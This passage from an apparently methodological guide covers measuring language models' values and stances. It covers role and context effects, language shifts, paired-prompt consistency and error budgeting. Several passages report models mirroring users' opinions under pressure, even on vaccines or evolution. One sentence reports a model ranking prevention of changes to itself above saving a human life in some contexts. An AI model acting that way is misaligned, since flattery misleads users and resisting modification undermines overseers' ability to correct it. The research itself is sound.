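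Moore and colleagues compared formats more directly by asking the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form, and found large models relatively consistent between the two. A stance on one question probably carries over more easily than a ranking of 301 abstract values. But Röttger and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's stances on the Political Compass didn't always carry over. A researcher who uses forced choice to save money can also ask a sample of the questions in open-ended form and report how often the stance changes.

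### Roles and themes

Didenko and colleagues built GYROval to test whether a model's values depend on the role it plays. The set has 224 two-option scenarios, one for every combination of seven themes, four roles and eight values. Half the scenarios belong to a scale from obedience to personal freedom (the "emancipative" end), and half to a scale from sacred to secular. A model's score is the share of its choices at the emancipative or secular end. Twenty models answered every scenario at least 30 times at temperature zero.

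The scores depended heavily on the role. On average, models scored 0.80 when judging someone else's behaviour, 0.67 when giving advice, 0.62 when choosing on a person's behalf and 0.57 when acting as an agent. Themes mattered almost as much, with averages from 0.55 for science to 0.76 for family. A question set made up mostly of judgements about other people would give much higher scores than one about tasks the model carries out itself. However, each role has its own scenarios, which may explain some of the difference between roles.

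To find out whether the models kept their order, the researchers ranked them within each role and calculated *Kendall's W*, which measures how well several rankings agree. It starts from the sum of each model's ranks. If the rankings agree, some models have very low totals and others very high ones. If they are unrelated, the totals are all similar. With m rankings of n models and no ties:

W = 12S / (m² × (n³ − n))

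S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's total and the average total. Suppose three models rank 1, 2 and 3 in one role and 1, 3 and 2 in another. Their totals are 2, 5 and 5, which average 4. S is then 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, and W is 72 / 96 = 0.75.

That is weaker agreement than it sounds, because W averages 1/m for random rankings, or 0.50 with two rankings. The average correlation between pairs of rankings, (mW − 1) / (m − 1), is easier to interpret because it averages 0 for random rankings. In the example it is 0.50.

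For the four roles, W was 0.74 on the emancipative scale and 0.51 on the secular one, compared with 0.25 for random rankings. These agreements are well above chance but far from perfect. Some disagreement is unavoidable, because each role has only 28 scenarios per scale and each theme only 16. The researchers estimated how much by shuffling scenarios between roles or themes, which gives the correlation they would expect if the condition made no difference to the ranking:

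| What changed | Scale | Average rank correlation | Expected if the condition made no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | Emancipative | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Role | Secular | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| Theme | Emancipative | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Theme | Secular | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| English or Russian | Emancipative | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| English or Russian | Secular | 0.79 | 1.00 |

On the secular scale, the models' rankings differed between themes about as much as they would by chance if theme had no effect. Roles did change the models' order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked first or second in every role on both scales, but models in the middle moved by 9 to 14 places out of 20, and the Russian model T-lite moved from 19th to 4th.

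Didenko and colleagues also report the gap between each model's highest and lowest scores across roles, which ranged from 0.07 to 0.46 on the emancipative scale. The smaller gaps could be due to chance. With 28 independent scenarios per role, a model that picked the emancipative option two thirds of the time regardless of role would still show a gap of about 0.18 on average. The gap of 0.50 for the model A-vibe on the secular scale is much harder to attribute to chance.

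GYROval presents its options in a fixed order, usually with the emancipative or secular option second, and this also affects the rankings. A habit of picking the second option would raise a model's score in every role, theme and language, which would make the rankings agree even if the models' values were inconsistent. Two of the 20 models, Alice AI LLM and YandexGPT, also gave identical answers to every scenario they both answered, so the panel effectively contains 19 models.

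### The task around the question

Users rarely ask a model a bare question about values. They ask for an article or an essay, and the model takes a position while writing it. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested five models in five *deployment contexts*: a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay, a video blog script, and a neutral prompt with no task. The model could reason for up to 768 tokens before choosing between two options, and it saw the options in both orders. The researchers collected more than 1.2 million choices.

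In the first experiment, models compared 15 countries on six traits, such as which country "has better vibes" or is more democratic. For each model and trait, the researchers compared the choices in every pair of contexts and found significant differences in 37% of comparisons. The share ranged from 25% for Llama 3.1 8B to 55% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

They then tested paraphrases and temperatures on Llama 3.3 70B. Changing the context made a significant difference in 22 of 60 comparisons (37%), paraphrasing in 3 of 30 (10%), and changing the temperature in 8 of 150 (5%). Chance alone produces about 5% at the usual significance threshold, so the results don't show that temperature mattered. For this model, a consistency test that used only paraphrases would have missed most of the variation that users of different products would encounter.

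The second experiment covered 50 outcomes, including saving a life, receiving money and a nuclear war. The rankings of all 50 barely changed between contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96. But when a list includes outcomes as different as a nuclear war and a gift of one dollar, its rankings can stay highly correlated even if similar outcomes change places. Among the outcomes about human life, the correlation between the two least similar contexts averaged 0.71 across models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to the AI itself above preventing one death in six of seven world regions when the task was a school essay, in two when it was a video script, and in none in the other contexts.

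The models' trade-offs between outcomes also changed. The researchers used the choices to estimate how much each model valued one outcome relative to another. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest of the five estimates was 2.47 times the lowest. That ratio overstates the typical change because random error also pushes the extremes apart. The average change between two contexts was a factor of 1.55.

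A neutral prompt is itself a context that can shift a model's answers. All five models ranked the richer countries of the Global North above their average across contexts when given the neutral prompt, and below that average when writing a video script. A researcher who asks only bare questions is therefore measuring a single context, which may be an unusual one.

It is less clear that this variation is a fault. A Reddit post should sound different from a news article, and Trhlik and colleagues could not tell whether a model's preferences had changed or only its prediction of what the user wanted. This distinction matters little if the aim is to describe what users receive. The best approach then is to sample the contexts in which people use the model, as IssueBench does with thousands of real writing requests.

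Similar levels of agreement can also lead researchers to opposite conclusions. Trhlik and colleagues ranked nine models by the emotions and personality traits in their texts, found an average W of 0.66 across the five contexts, and concluded that the rankings depend on context. Didenko and colleagues found W values of 0.74 and 0.51 across roles and concluded that the rankings are largely preserved. Both conclusions are defensible, since all these values are well above chance and well below 1. The models in the first study were also closer together. Their median difference was 0.3 percentage points, so tiny changes could reorder them, while GYROval scores in the second study ranged from 55% to 84%.

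### Languages

Developers usually offer the same model in many languages, but researchers test it mostly in English. Eleven of GYROval's models also answered a Russian translation of the questions. Their scores shifted by an average of 0.03 on the emancipative scale and 0.04 on the secular one, and the largest shift was 0.07. None of the shifts was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons, and the models' rankings stayed similar.

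Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found much larger changes with the Political Compass. They gave five models the official English, Spanish and French versions, one statement at a time, and repeated each version four times. These are the economic scores, where lower numbers are further left:

| Model | English | Spanish | French |
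|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −5.7 | −3.5 | −0.9 |
| GPT-4o | −5.7 | −5.7 | −6.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | −5.7 | −5.8 | −7.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | −6.3 | −6.3 | −6.0 |
| Mistral Large | −4.9 | −6.6 | −6.2 |

Every model is on the economic left in every language, but their order changes from one language to another. Of the ten pairs of models, four switch places on the economic scale between English and Spanish, and four between English and French. On the social scale, four pairs switch in Spanish and five in French. Two random orderings of five models would differ on five pairs on average, so the English ranking barely predicts the other two. Mistral Large accounts for all four economic reversals in Spanish, because it is furthest right in English and furthest left in Spanish.

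A bad translation could produce such shifts, so the researchers repeated the test with independent machine translations. Of the 13 shifts that had not depended on a few particular statements, 12 reappeared in the same direction. They also paraphrased all three versions by translating them into German and back. This changed several results, and GPT-3.5's 2.1-point move to the right in Spanish disappeared. Rewording the English version moved the economic scores of four models by 0.9 to 2.5 points, about as much as many of the shifts between languages.

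Wording may not explain the whole change, because the paraphrased answers came from separate sessions and translating a statement into German and back can alter its meaning. Still, a study with one wording per language can't separate the effect of language from the effect of wording. To do that, the researcher needs several paraphrases in each language and should check whether answers differ more between languages than between paraphrases in the same language.

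The Political Compass may also exaggerate the effect. Only 18 of its statements count toward the economic score, and five of those accounted for 57% of the changes between English and Spanish. When Levy Yeyati and colleagues used another political questionnaire, they again found differences between languages, but in other models and sometimes in the opposite direction. They also cite a 2026 study by Weeber and colleagues, who put 239 statements from voting advice applications to six models in five European languages and found very few significant differences.

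Moore and colleagues likewise found large models relatively consistent when they translated questions between English, Chinese, German and Japanese. Together, these results don't support a general rule that models change their politics with the language, though they do justify testing each language separately before making claims about its users. Labelling errors, such as the apparently reversed Chinese labels in ValueConsistency, can also make a consistent model appear to switch stances.

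### Prompts that assume an answer

A prompt can also presuppose the model's position, as VAL-Bench's paired prompts do for opposite sides of a dispute. A judge model rates how far the two answers agree, from −2 for complete disagreement to 2 for complete agreement. Gupta and colleagues average these ratings over all the issues and convert the result to a scale from 0 to 100:

score = (average rating + 2) × 100 / 4

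Pairs with refusals get fixed ratings: 2 if the model refuses both prompts, the same as perfect agreement, and 0 if it refuses only one, which is worth 50 points. A model that refused every prompt would therefore score 100.

Scores ranged from 7 for a base model to 69 for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 68, and the chat version of GPT-5 scored 19. Reasoning before answering raised the score of Alibaba's Qwen3 235B from 43 to 57 but made no difference to Claude Sonnet 4's score.

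Gupta and colleagues attribute much of the variation between models to refusals, and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused both prompts on 15% of the issues and one prompt on another 30%. But the published rates can be used to recalculate each model's score on only the issues where it answered both prompts. Claude 3.5 Haiku would then score about 71. Claude Sonnet 4 would score about 69 and GPT-5 about 19, so refusals explain almost none of the gap between them.

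Answers in which Claude Sonnet 4 said it lacked information explain a little more of its lead. The model gave such answers to both prompts on 15% of the issues. Even if the judge gave all of those pairs full marks, the model would still score about 63 on the rest, so most of its lead must come from answers that took compatible positions or challenged the premise of one of the prompts.

The judge also makes the differences look smaller than they are. Human annotators scored a set of consistent answers constructed for calibration at 99, while the judge scored it at 82. On a set of contradictory answers, the humans gave 3 and the judge gave 8. If the judge makes similar errors on real answers, the human scores would be around 82 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 18 for GPT-5.

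A model can score low on VAL-Bench without being politically biased. If it argues well for whichever side the user requests, it looks inconsistent on VAL-Bench but can do well on the evaluations of political even-handedness that OpenAI published in October 2025 and Anthropic in November 2025. Anthropic's evaluation also uses paired prompts from opposing sides, but it compares how well the model handles each prompt, so a model can do well by arguing both sides with equal care. OpenAI's evaluation counts it as bias when a model presents a political opinion as its own or covers one side more fully than the other.

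A good argument supports VAL-Bench. Suppose one user asks a model why it believes that sweatshops harm workers, and another asks why it believes that they help. If the model gives each a confident explanation in its own voice, both users become more certain of what they already thought, and neither knows what the model told the other. When the issue depends on facts, the model has also misled at least one of them.

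The case for even-handedness is based on a different kind of user, such as a student preparing for a debate, who needs the best arguments for the assigned side and already knows that the other side has arguments too. A model that writes a strong speech for one party and lectures the supporters of the other treats them unequally. That model would still score well on VAL-Bench, because both of its answers favor the same side.

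The two standards conflict less when the request is clear. "Write the strongest case for sweatshops" is a writing task, so the response reveals little about the model's own position. A model answering "Do you think sweatshops help workers?" should give its own position, which should not depend on who is asking. VAL-Bench's "Explain why you believe" is ambiguous because a model can reasonably treat it as a writing exercise. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by using a neutral question to ask for the model's position, separately requesting an argument for each side, and reporting the two results under different names.

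### Users who argue

The tests so far use a single prompt, but in a longer conversation the model may give way when the user pushes back. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* describes a test of 13 models on 38 topics, in Brazilian Portuguese. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, played a user who supported a claim, opposed it or was undecided. In some conversations, this user kept asking for the tested model's opinion, with growing pressure over five turns. In others, the user argued about the topic without ever asking for an opinion. A judge model then decided which side the tested model took in its last reply.

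A model mirrored the user on a topic if it sided with the supporter in one conversation and the opponent in another. Half of the models did so on at least 50% of topics when the user asked for an opinion, and on at least 79% when the user argued:

| Model | Mirrored the user when asked for its opinion | Mirrored the user in a debate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 34% | 95% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21% | 87% |
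| GPT-5.4 | 55% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24% | 37% |
| Kimi K2 | 32% | 24% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5% | 8% |

The differences between models are large, so mirroring the user's view is avoidable. Small differences mean less, because a single topic is worth 2.6 percentage points. The debate figures may also overstate how often models adopted the user's view. Nobody asked the model for its opinion, so the judge had to infer it from whether the model conceded points or resisted them. A model that tells two opposing users that each has made a strong argument could count as agreeing with both. But some models gave way even on vaccines, climate change and evolution, where politeness does little to justify it.

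A topic score can hide mirroring. A model that always sides with the user averages 0.5 across supporters and opponents, the same as one that stays neutral with both. As in counterbalancing, researchers can include equal numbers of users from each side, then report half the difference between the two sides' scores alongside the average. Suppose a model scores 0.9 on euthanasia with supporters and 0.3 with opponents. Testing it only with supporters would make it look like a firm advocate, but its average stance is 0.6, and the user's opinion moves the score by 0.3 in either direction.

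## How precise an estimate for one topic can be

The score for a topic such as euthanasia changes if a researcher asks different questions, rewords the original ones or runs the same prompts again. The likely size of that change determines whether a score of 0.70 shows that the model leans toward support. The size usually depends much more on how many questions the researcher asks than on how many answers the model gives.

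### The error of a topic score

Each answer's score is the sum of four parts:

- the model's average stance over all the questions that a researcher might have asked about the topic
- the question's deviation from that average
- the paraphrase's deviation from its question
- the chance deviation of that particular answer

A *variance component* is the variance (average squared size) of one kind of deviation. *Brittlebench* (2026) likewise splits scores on reworded benchmark questions into differences between questions, between rewordings of a question and between runs.

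Averaging n independent deviations divides their variance by n. With Q questions, P paraphrases of each question and R repeats of each paraphrase, the topic score averages over Q question deviations, Q × P paraphrase deviations and Q × P × R chance deviations. If all of these are independent, their variances add up:

variance of the topic score = question variance / Q + paraphrase variance / (Q × P) + repeat variance / (Q × P × R)

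The square root of this is the standard error, and 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score give the 95% margin.

The following numbers are only an illustration. Suppose the question variance is 0.09, the paraphrase variance 0.0225 and the repeat variance 0.09. Questions then typically differ from the topic's average by 0.30, and paraphrases from their question by 0.15. A model that supports the topic in 90% of repeats and opposes it in 10% has a repeat variance of 0.09. With 60 calls, the researcher could choose among these designs:

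| Questions | Paraphrases of each | Repeats of each | Question term | Paraphrase term | Repeat term | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 3 | 0.0225 | 0.0011 | 0.0015 | ±0.31 |
| 20 | 3 | 1 | 0.0045 | 0.0004 | 0.0015 | ±0.16 |
| 60 | 1 | 1 | 0.0015 | 0.0004 | 0.0015 | ±0.11 |

With four questions, a score of 0.70 isn't enough to tell which side the model is on, because the range runs from 0.39 to the top of the scale. With 20 questions, the range is 0.54 to 0.86, entirely on the side of support. The four-question design resembles ValueConsistency's. Even with unlimited paraphrases and repeats, four questions would leave a margin of 0.29.

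Total variance will differ from topic to topic. Scores between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above average × (1 − average), so a topic with an average of 0.95 has a total variance of at most 0.0475, less than a quarter of the 0.2025 in the example. Topics on which a model takes a firm stance therefore usually need fewer calls to reach the same precision than topics with an average near 0.5.

The design with 60 questions is also harder to carry out than it appears from the table, because few topics have 60 clearly different questions. If a language model writes 60 questions about euthanasia but they are really 20 questions in three wordings each, the researcher will report a margin of 0.11 when the true margin is 0.16.

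### Why repeats help least

Any extra call reduces the repeat term, even if it reuses an old prompt. A new paraphrase also reduces the paraphrase term, and a new question reduces all three terms. So if all calls cost the same, repeating a prompt is never better than using a new paraphrase or a new question.

Suppose the researcher has asked four questions in five wordings each, using each wording once. This takes 20 calls and gives a margin of 0.33. Using another 40 calls to repeat the same wordings lowers the margin to 0.31. Using those 40 calls instead to ask eight more questions, also in five wordings each, lowers it to 0.19.

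In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured the benefit of repeats by giving 99 programming problems to 16 models, five times under each of two prompts. Compared with a single run, even unlimited repeats would narrow the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the model that benefited most. On about 80% of the problems, a model either passed all five runs or failed all five, so there was little random variation to average out. Repeats may help more with opinion questions, because the study used a low temperature of 0.3 and opinions may vary more between runs than success on a programming problem. With the illustrative variances above and one wording per question, unlimited repeats would narrow the interval by about 25%.

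Repeats make more sense when questions are expensive. A researcher may need an hour to write and check a good question, while a model call costs a fraction of a cent. Zhou and colleagues give a formula for the best number of answers per question:

best number = √(variance within questions × cost of a question / (variance between questions × cost of a call))

On their programming problems, repeats became worthwhile once a problem cost more than about 3.5 calls. In the euthanasia example, the variance within questions, from paraphrases and repeats together, is 0.1125, and the variance between questions is 0.09, a ratio of 1.25. If a new question costs as much as 20 calls and paraphrases are free, the best number of answers per question is √(1.25 × 20) = 5. Those five answers should come from five different paraphrases, because exact repeats would cost the same but leave more of the variance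 from paraphrasing.

### Fixed questions and sampled questions

The formula treats the questions as a sample from the many that the researcher could have asked. This is right for a claim such as "the model supports euthanasia", which is meant to hold for questions outside the set. But sometimes the researcher cares only about the chosen questions. For example, an election authority may want to know how a chatbot answers the 30 questions in its official voting guide. In that case, the question term drops out of the formula.

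In the 60-call example, dropping the question term reduces the margin of the four-question design from 0.31 to 0.10. If the exact wordings are fixed too, only the repeat term remains, so all three designs have a margin of 0.08 and only more repeats can make the score more precise.

*New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes between the same two aims for tests with right and wrong answers. It calls performance on the fixed questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance on the wider range of similar questions "generalized accuracy". Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy even when the evidence is too weak to conclude that they differ in generalized accuracy.

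A common mistake is to pool all the answers and calculate the standard error as if they were independent, which gives the wrong result both for a fixed set of questions and for new ones. On the programming problems, Zhou and colleagues found that the pooled interval was about twice as wide as it should have been for the fixed set and about half as wide as it should have been for new problems. It is too wide for a fixed set because pooling counts the differences between questions as noise. Those differences do add noise to an estimate for new questions, but pooling divides that noise by the number of answers instead of the number of questions, which makes the interval too narrow.

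Treating questions as a random sample is still an idealisation. Nobody draws questions about euthanasia from a complete list, and a language model that writes them may keep returning to the same few aspects of the topic. The margin of error accounts for chance variation among the kinds of questions the writer tends to produce, but not for aspects the writer never considers.

A narrow topic may have so few sensible questions that their number affects the precision of the estimate. If only ten exist and the researcher asks four, the question term shrinks by 40%, because the score already includes 40% of the possible questions. If the researcher asks all ten, the term disappears.

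### Effective sample size

The *effective sample size* is the number of independent answers that would give the same precision as the researcher's correlated answers. In the 60-call example, it is 8 with four questions, 32 with 20 questions, and 60 with 60 questions.

When every question gets the same number of answers, a formula by the survey statistician Leslie Kish gives the effective sample size. Let n be the number of answers per question and ρ the correlation between two answers to the same question. Then:

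design effect = 1 + (n − 1) × ρ

effective sample size = number of answers / design effect

If answers to the same question are unrelated, ρ is 0, the design effect is 1 and every answer counts in full. If they are always identical, ρ is 1, the design effect is n and all the answers to a question count as one.

GYROval, the set of two-option scenarios about personal freedom and secular values, came close to the second case. Didenko and colleagues asked most models each question 30 times at temperature zero, or 6,750 answers for the 225 questions in the file. The median correlation was 0.985, so the design effect was about 1 + 29 × 0.985 = 29.6, and the 6,750 answers gave an estimate about as precise as 228 independent ones would. Each of the 20 models gave between 6,338 and 11,200 usable answers, equivalent to between 214 and 296 independent ones. Treating all the answers as independent would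 have made the standard errors about 5.5 times too small.

Didenko and colleagues avoided this error by averaging the repeats of each question before the analysis. They use the repeats to report how often a model gives the same answer to the same question. A few repeats would have been enough for that, and they could have used the remaining calls to ask the questions with the options in reverse order.

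Above temperature zero, the correlation between repeated answers depends heavily on the model. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) had three models predict the survey answers of 340 people, ten times each. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, the correlation was 0.97 or 0.98, so ten answers gave barely more information than one. For GPT-5.4-mini, it was 0.60 on one survey question and 0.77 on the other, so ten answers gave about as much information as 1.6 and 1.3 independent answers, respectively. These correlations partly reflect how much the 340 people differed, so a researcher shouldn't reuse them for questions about a model's own stance.

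### Standard errors by question

A researcher doesn't need to know any of these correlations to get a valid standard error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises averaging all the answers to each question first, then calculating the standard error from the spread of those averages:

standard error = standard deviation of the question averages / √Q

The question averages already contain whatever noise the paraphrases and repeats have left, so this one calculation covers all three sources of error.

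Suppose a model answers four questions about euthanasia 15 times each, and supports it in 14, 12, 4 and 12 of the answers. The topic score is 42 / 60 = 0.70. The question averages are 0.93, 0.80, 0.27 and 0.80, with a standard deviation of 0.30, so the standard error is 0.30 / √4 = 0.15. Treating the 60 answers as independent would give a standard error of √(0.70 × 0.30 / 60) = 0.06, and the score would look like clear support.

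Four averages are also too few to estimate their spread well. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, recommends replacing 1.96 with a larger multiplier from the t distribution when there are very few questions. For four questions, the multiplier is 3.18, which makes the margin 0.47. The researcher can then say almost nothing about the topic as a whole, although the model did oppose euthanasia in most of its answers to the third question.

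The same reasoning applies to scores that average over many topics. Questions on the same topic tend to get similar answers, so the researcher has to calculate the standard error with the topic as the unit. Miller calls this a *clustered* standard error. On three tests of reading and mathematics, Miller found that clustered standard errors were between 1.1 and 3 times as large as ordinary ones. One of the tests consists of 250 mathematics problems translated into several languages, 2,500 questions in all, and clustering nearly doubled its standard error. A researcher who pools the translations in ValueConsistency would also need to account for similar answers to translations of the same question.

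### Temperature zero

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove the repeat term, because the noise can reappear as larger differences between questions.

Miller's example uses true-or-false questions, but the arithmetic is the same for support and opposition. Suppose that at temperature 1, a model's probability of supporting the topic is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. The question variance is then 1/12, and the average repeat variance is 1/6. With one answer per question, the total variance is 1/12 + 1/6 = 1/4. At temperature zero, the model always supports the topic on questions where its probability is above one half and always opposes it on the others. The repeat variance is now zero, but the question variance has tripled to 1/4.

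With one answer per question, then, setting the temperature to zero doesn't make the estimate more precise. Asking every question four times at temperature 1 would have reduced the variance to 1/12 + 1/24 = 1/8, but at temperature zero it stays at 1/4 however often the researcher asks.

Temperature can also change the score itself. If the model's probability of supporting the topic is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1 across questions, it supports the topic in 67% of its answers at temperature 1. At temperature zero, it supports the topic on every question where that probability is above one half, which is 75% of them. Adding questions would make the 75% estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 67%.

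A researcher studying a product that runs at temperature zero should test it at that setting. Otherwise, Miller recommends leaving the temperature alone and, if the model answers without reasoning first, reading the answer probabilities. A probability of 0.70 for "yes" is the share of "yes" answers that endless repeats would give, so the repeat term disappears. In the example with 60 questions, this would reduce the margin from 0.11 to 0.08.

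Temperature zero doesn't guarantee identical answers. Didenko and colleagues cite a test by the company Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 runs of one prompt produced 80 different texts, because the computer's results depended slightly on which other requests it was processing at the same time. Stored replies can also make answers look more consistent than they are, at any temperature. Anand discovered that a service between the researcher and the models had stored earlier replies and returned exact copies for 99.8% of the repeats, which made the repeat variance look like zero. A researcher can catch this by checking whether each reply has its own ID.

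### Estimating the components in a pilot

*Generalizability theory*, developed for educational tests, gives researchers a way to choose a design before running the full study. They first run a small pilot to estimate the variance components, then put those estimates into the error formula for untried designs and pick the best one.

Suppose a pilot covers 30 topics, with four questions per topic, three paraphrases per question and two repeats per paraphrase. This takes 720 calls. The researcher then works upward from the repeats:

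1. The variance between the two repeats of a prompt, averaged over all prompts, is the repeat variance. Say it is 0.09.
2. The averages of the paraphrases of a question have a variance of 0.0675. Of this, 0.09 / 2 = 0.045 is left over from the repeats, so the paraphrase variance is 0.0225.
3. The averages of the questions on a topic have a variance of 0.1125. Of this, 0.0675 / 3 = 0.0225 is left over from the paraphrases and repeats, so the question variance is 0.09.

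When a component is close to zero, the subtraction can give a negative number, which the researcher can treat as zero. The pilot needs at least two repeats per prompt, because the researcher can't distinguish a lasting peculiarity of a prompt from chance with only one answer to it. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability* explains this for tests with right and wrong answers. This is the best reason to run repeats, and two or three are enough.

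Estimates from only a few questions or wordings are very rough. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) gives an example with four wordings of an instruction, where the estimated variance between wordings is 0.053, with a 95% interval from 0.016 to 0.996. Combining many topics makes the estimate much more precise, because 30 topics with four questions each provide 90 independent comparisons between questions, instead of the three from a single topic. But the combined estimate is an average over topics, so it will be too high for topics on which the model is firm and too low for some of the others.

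*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) suggests that a pilot of about 180 calls can be enough to identify the largest source of error. The pilot would use 30 questions or texts, two wordings of the instruction and three repeats.

Generalizability theory often expresses the result as a reliability between 0 and 1:

reliability = variance between topics / (variance between topics + error variance of a topic score)

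If a model's true topic scores have a variance of 0.0625, the three 60-call designs have reliabilities of 0.71, 0.91 and 0.95. Reliability measures how well the scores separate topics. It would be low for a model with similar stances on every topic, even if each score were precise, so the margin is more useful to someone who cares about a single topic.

Agreement between repeats can be misleading, as a simulated example by Kishore shows. In it, three language models rated 120 short texts by learners of English, using four wordings of the instructions and five repeats. For one model with one wording, agreement between repeats was 0.93. But the reliability of a single rating was only 0.74 once differences between wordings and models counted as error. Five repeats raised it to 0.78, while four calls spread over two wordings and two models raised it to 0.88.

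High reliability doesn't rule out bias. Kishore built a preference for longer texts into all three simulated models, which increased their agreement and made the ratings look more reliable. A tendency to answer "yes" can also make topic scores look more reliable if the share of questions where "yes" means support differs between topics.

### Errors that more questions do not reduce

The error formula assumes that errors on different questions are independent. But researchers usually put the same instruction before every question, such as a request to answer with one word, and it may push all the answers in the same direction. Messing's formula therefore includes another term, the variance between instructions divided by the number of instructions. With only one instruction, asking more questions doesn't reduce this term.

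The usual confidence interval becomes less trustworthy as the number of questions grows, because it narrows around a score that the instruction has shifted. In Messing's test of models that rated ideology on a five-point scale, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 49% of the time. Accounting for variation between instructions and between rating models raised this to 93%. Writing several versions of the instruction and dividing the questions among them requires no extra model calls.

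All the answers also share a stance classifier. Anand used about 350,000 quality scores to study the effect of relying on one judge model. Nine judges rated answers from 42 systems (14 models with three prompt setups each) on a scale from 0 to 5. The questions came from three well-known benchmarks and one new set.

Some judges consistently liked particular systems more than other judges did. If one judge has a soft spot for a system's style, it affects the scores on every question, so asking more questions doesn't average it out. With a single judge and unlimited questions, reliability therefore approaches a ceiling:

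ceiling = variance between systems / (variance between systems + variance of the judges' leanings toward particular systems)

With all nine judges in the calculation, the ceiling for a single judge was between 0.60 and 0.79 across the four question sets, below the 0.80 that researchers often want. However, the nine included an outdated judge and a deliberately weak one. With only the six current judges, the ceilings rose to between just under 0.80 and 0.93. The lowest was on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, where reaching 0.80 with 30 questions would take five judges.

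The judging format mattered even more. When judges chose the better of two answers instead of giving a score, the ceiling was 0.986, although this test covered only 11 systems. This format also introduced a new error, since a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first.

The same formula applies to stance classification, but with different numbers. A classifier that reads one model's careful style as neutrality may do so on every question. The ceiling is probably higher than for quality scores, because whether a text supports euthanasia is a narrower question than how good it is. The two judges in Huang's test of moral dilemmas agreed almost perfectly, which also suggests a higher ceiling. Forced-choice answers don't need a judge, so this ceiling doesn't apply to them.

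Disagreement between judges does not always put a ceiling on precision. In Messing's study, three judges labelled answers as safe or unsafe, and disagreement about individual answers made up 44% of the variance. But the judges disagreed more about which answers were unsafe than about how many were, and that kind of disagreement averages out over more questions. Researchers can check which kind they have by having a second classifier label a sample of the answers and comparing the topic scores. If the two classifiers disagree on individual answers but produce the same topic scores, one classifier is enough.

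The classifier's instructions need the same check. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) reports that labels on interpretive tasks change with the wording of the instructions, even when the meaning stays the same. Messing compared 45 combinations of judge, wording and temperature on the task of deciding which country each of 50 texts favored. The average combination matched the majority of nine human raters 76% of the time, with a range of 66% to 84%. Averaging over judges and temperatures gave 80% agreement.

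Differences between classifiers can considerably widen the margin for one topic. Suppose that classifiers' scores for the same topic typically differ from their common average by 0.05. With one classifier, the margin of the 60-question design rises from 0.11 to 0.15, and it would still be 0.10 with unlimited questions. Having three classifiers label the same 60 answers reduces the margin to 0.13 without any further calls to the model under test. If all three make the same error on the topic, the score is wrong by that amount, and the margin does not include this error.

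## Dividing a fixed budget among many topics

Every call that a researcher spends on euthanasia is one fewer for the other topics. Suppose the budget is 12,000 calls, each call asks a different question, and the answers have a total variance of 0.2025, as in the euthanasia example. Dividing the calls equally gives these 95% margins:

| Topics | Calls per topic | Margin if every call asks a new question | Margin with only 20 distinct questions per topic |
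|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12 | ±0.25 | ±0.25 |
| 300 | 40 | ±0.14 | ±0.17 |
| 60 | 200 | ±0.06 | ±0.14 |

With 1,000 topics, only scores above about 0.75 or below 0.25 show which side the model is on. With 300 topics the limits are 0.64 and 0.36, and with 60 they are 0.56 and 0.44. The margin around 0.5 shrinks with the square root of the number of questions per topic, so halving it takes four times as many questions per topic, and the same budget then covers only a quarter as many topics.

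The margin of 0.06 is rarely achievable, because few topics support 200 distinct questions. The last column shows the margin if the researcher can write only 20 questions per topic and uses the remaining calls for paraphrases. Going from 300 topics to 60 then lowers the margin only from 0.17 to 0.14, a small improvement for the loss of 240 topics.

### How existing sets spend their calls

Researchers have divided their calls among topics in very different ways. VAL-Bench has thousands of issues and one pair of prompts for each, while Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, made 4,200 calls about each of 100 outcomes.

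| Question set | Topics | What varies within a topic | Calls per topic | Calls per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ValueConsistency, without translations | 180 | About 4 questions, 5 wordings of each | 21 | 3,793 |
| IssueBench, main experiments | 212 | 3 framings, 1,000 writing tasks, 5 answers to each | 15,000 | 3.18 million |
| VAL-Bench, test portion | 11,475 | 1 pair of opposing prompts | 2 | 22,950 |
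| Ajayi and colleagues | 100 | 7 versions of an outcome, 30 alternatives, 20 trials of each | 4,200 | 420,000 |

With the illustrative variances, asking four questions in five wordings each gives a margin of 0.33, while asking 20 different questions would give 0.20. Moore and colleagues needed the paraphrases to measure consistency, but someone who reuses ValueConsistency to estimate a model's position on single topics will get very rough answers.

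IssueBench is at the other extreme, with 1,000 writing tasks per issue. The margin for a neutrally worded issue therefore can't exceed about 0.03, however much the tasks differ. But that margin applies only to tasks that name the issue in one particular way, such as "the ethics of abortion", and a user might ask for a text about "abortion rights" or "the right to life" instead. If changing the name typically shifts the score by 0.10, the margin for the issue under any reasonable name is 0.20, and more writing tasks won't reduce it. Using five names and drawing one answer per prompt instead of five would require the same number of answers and reduce the margin to about 0.09.

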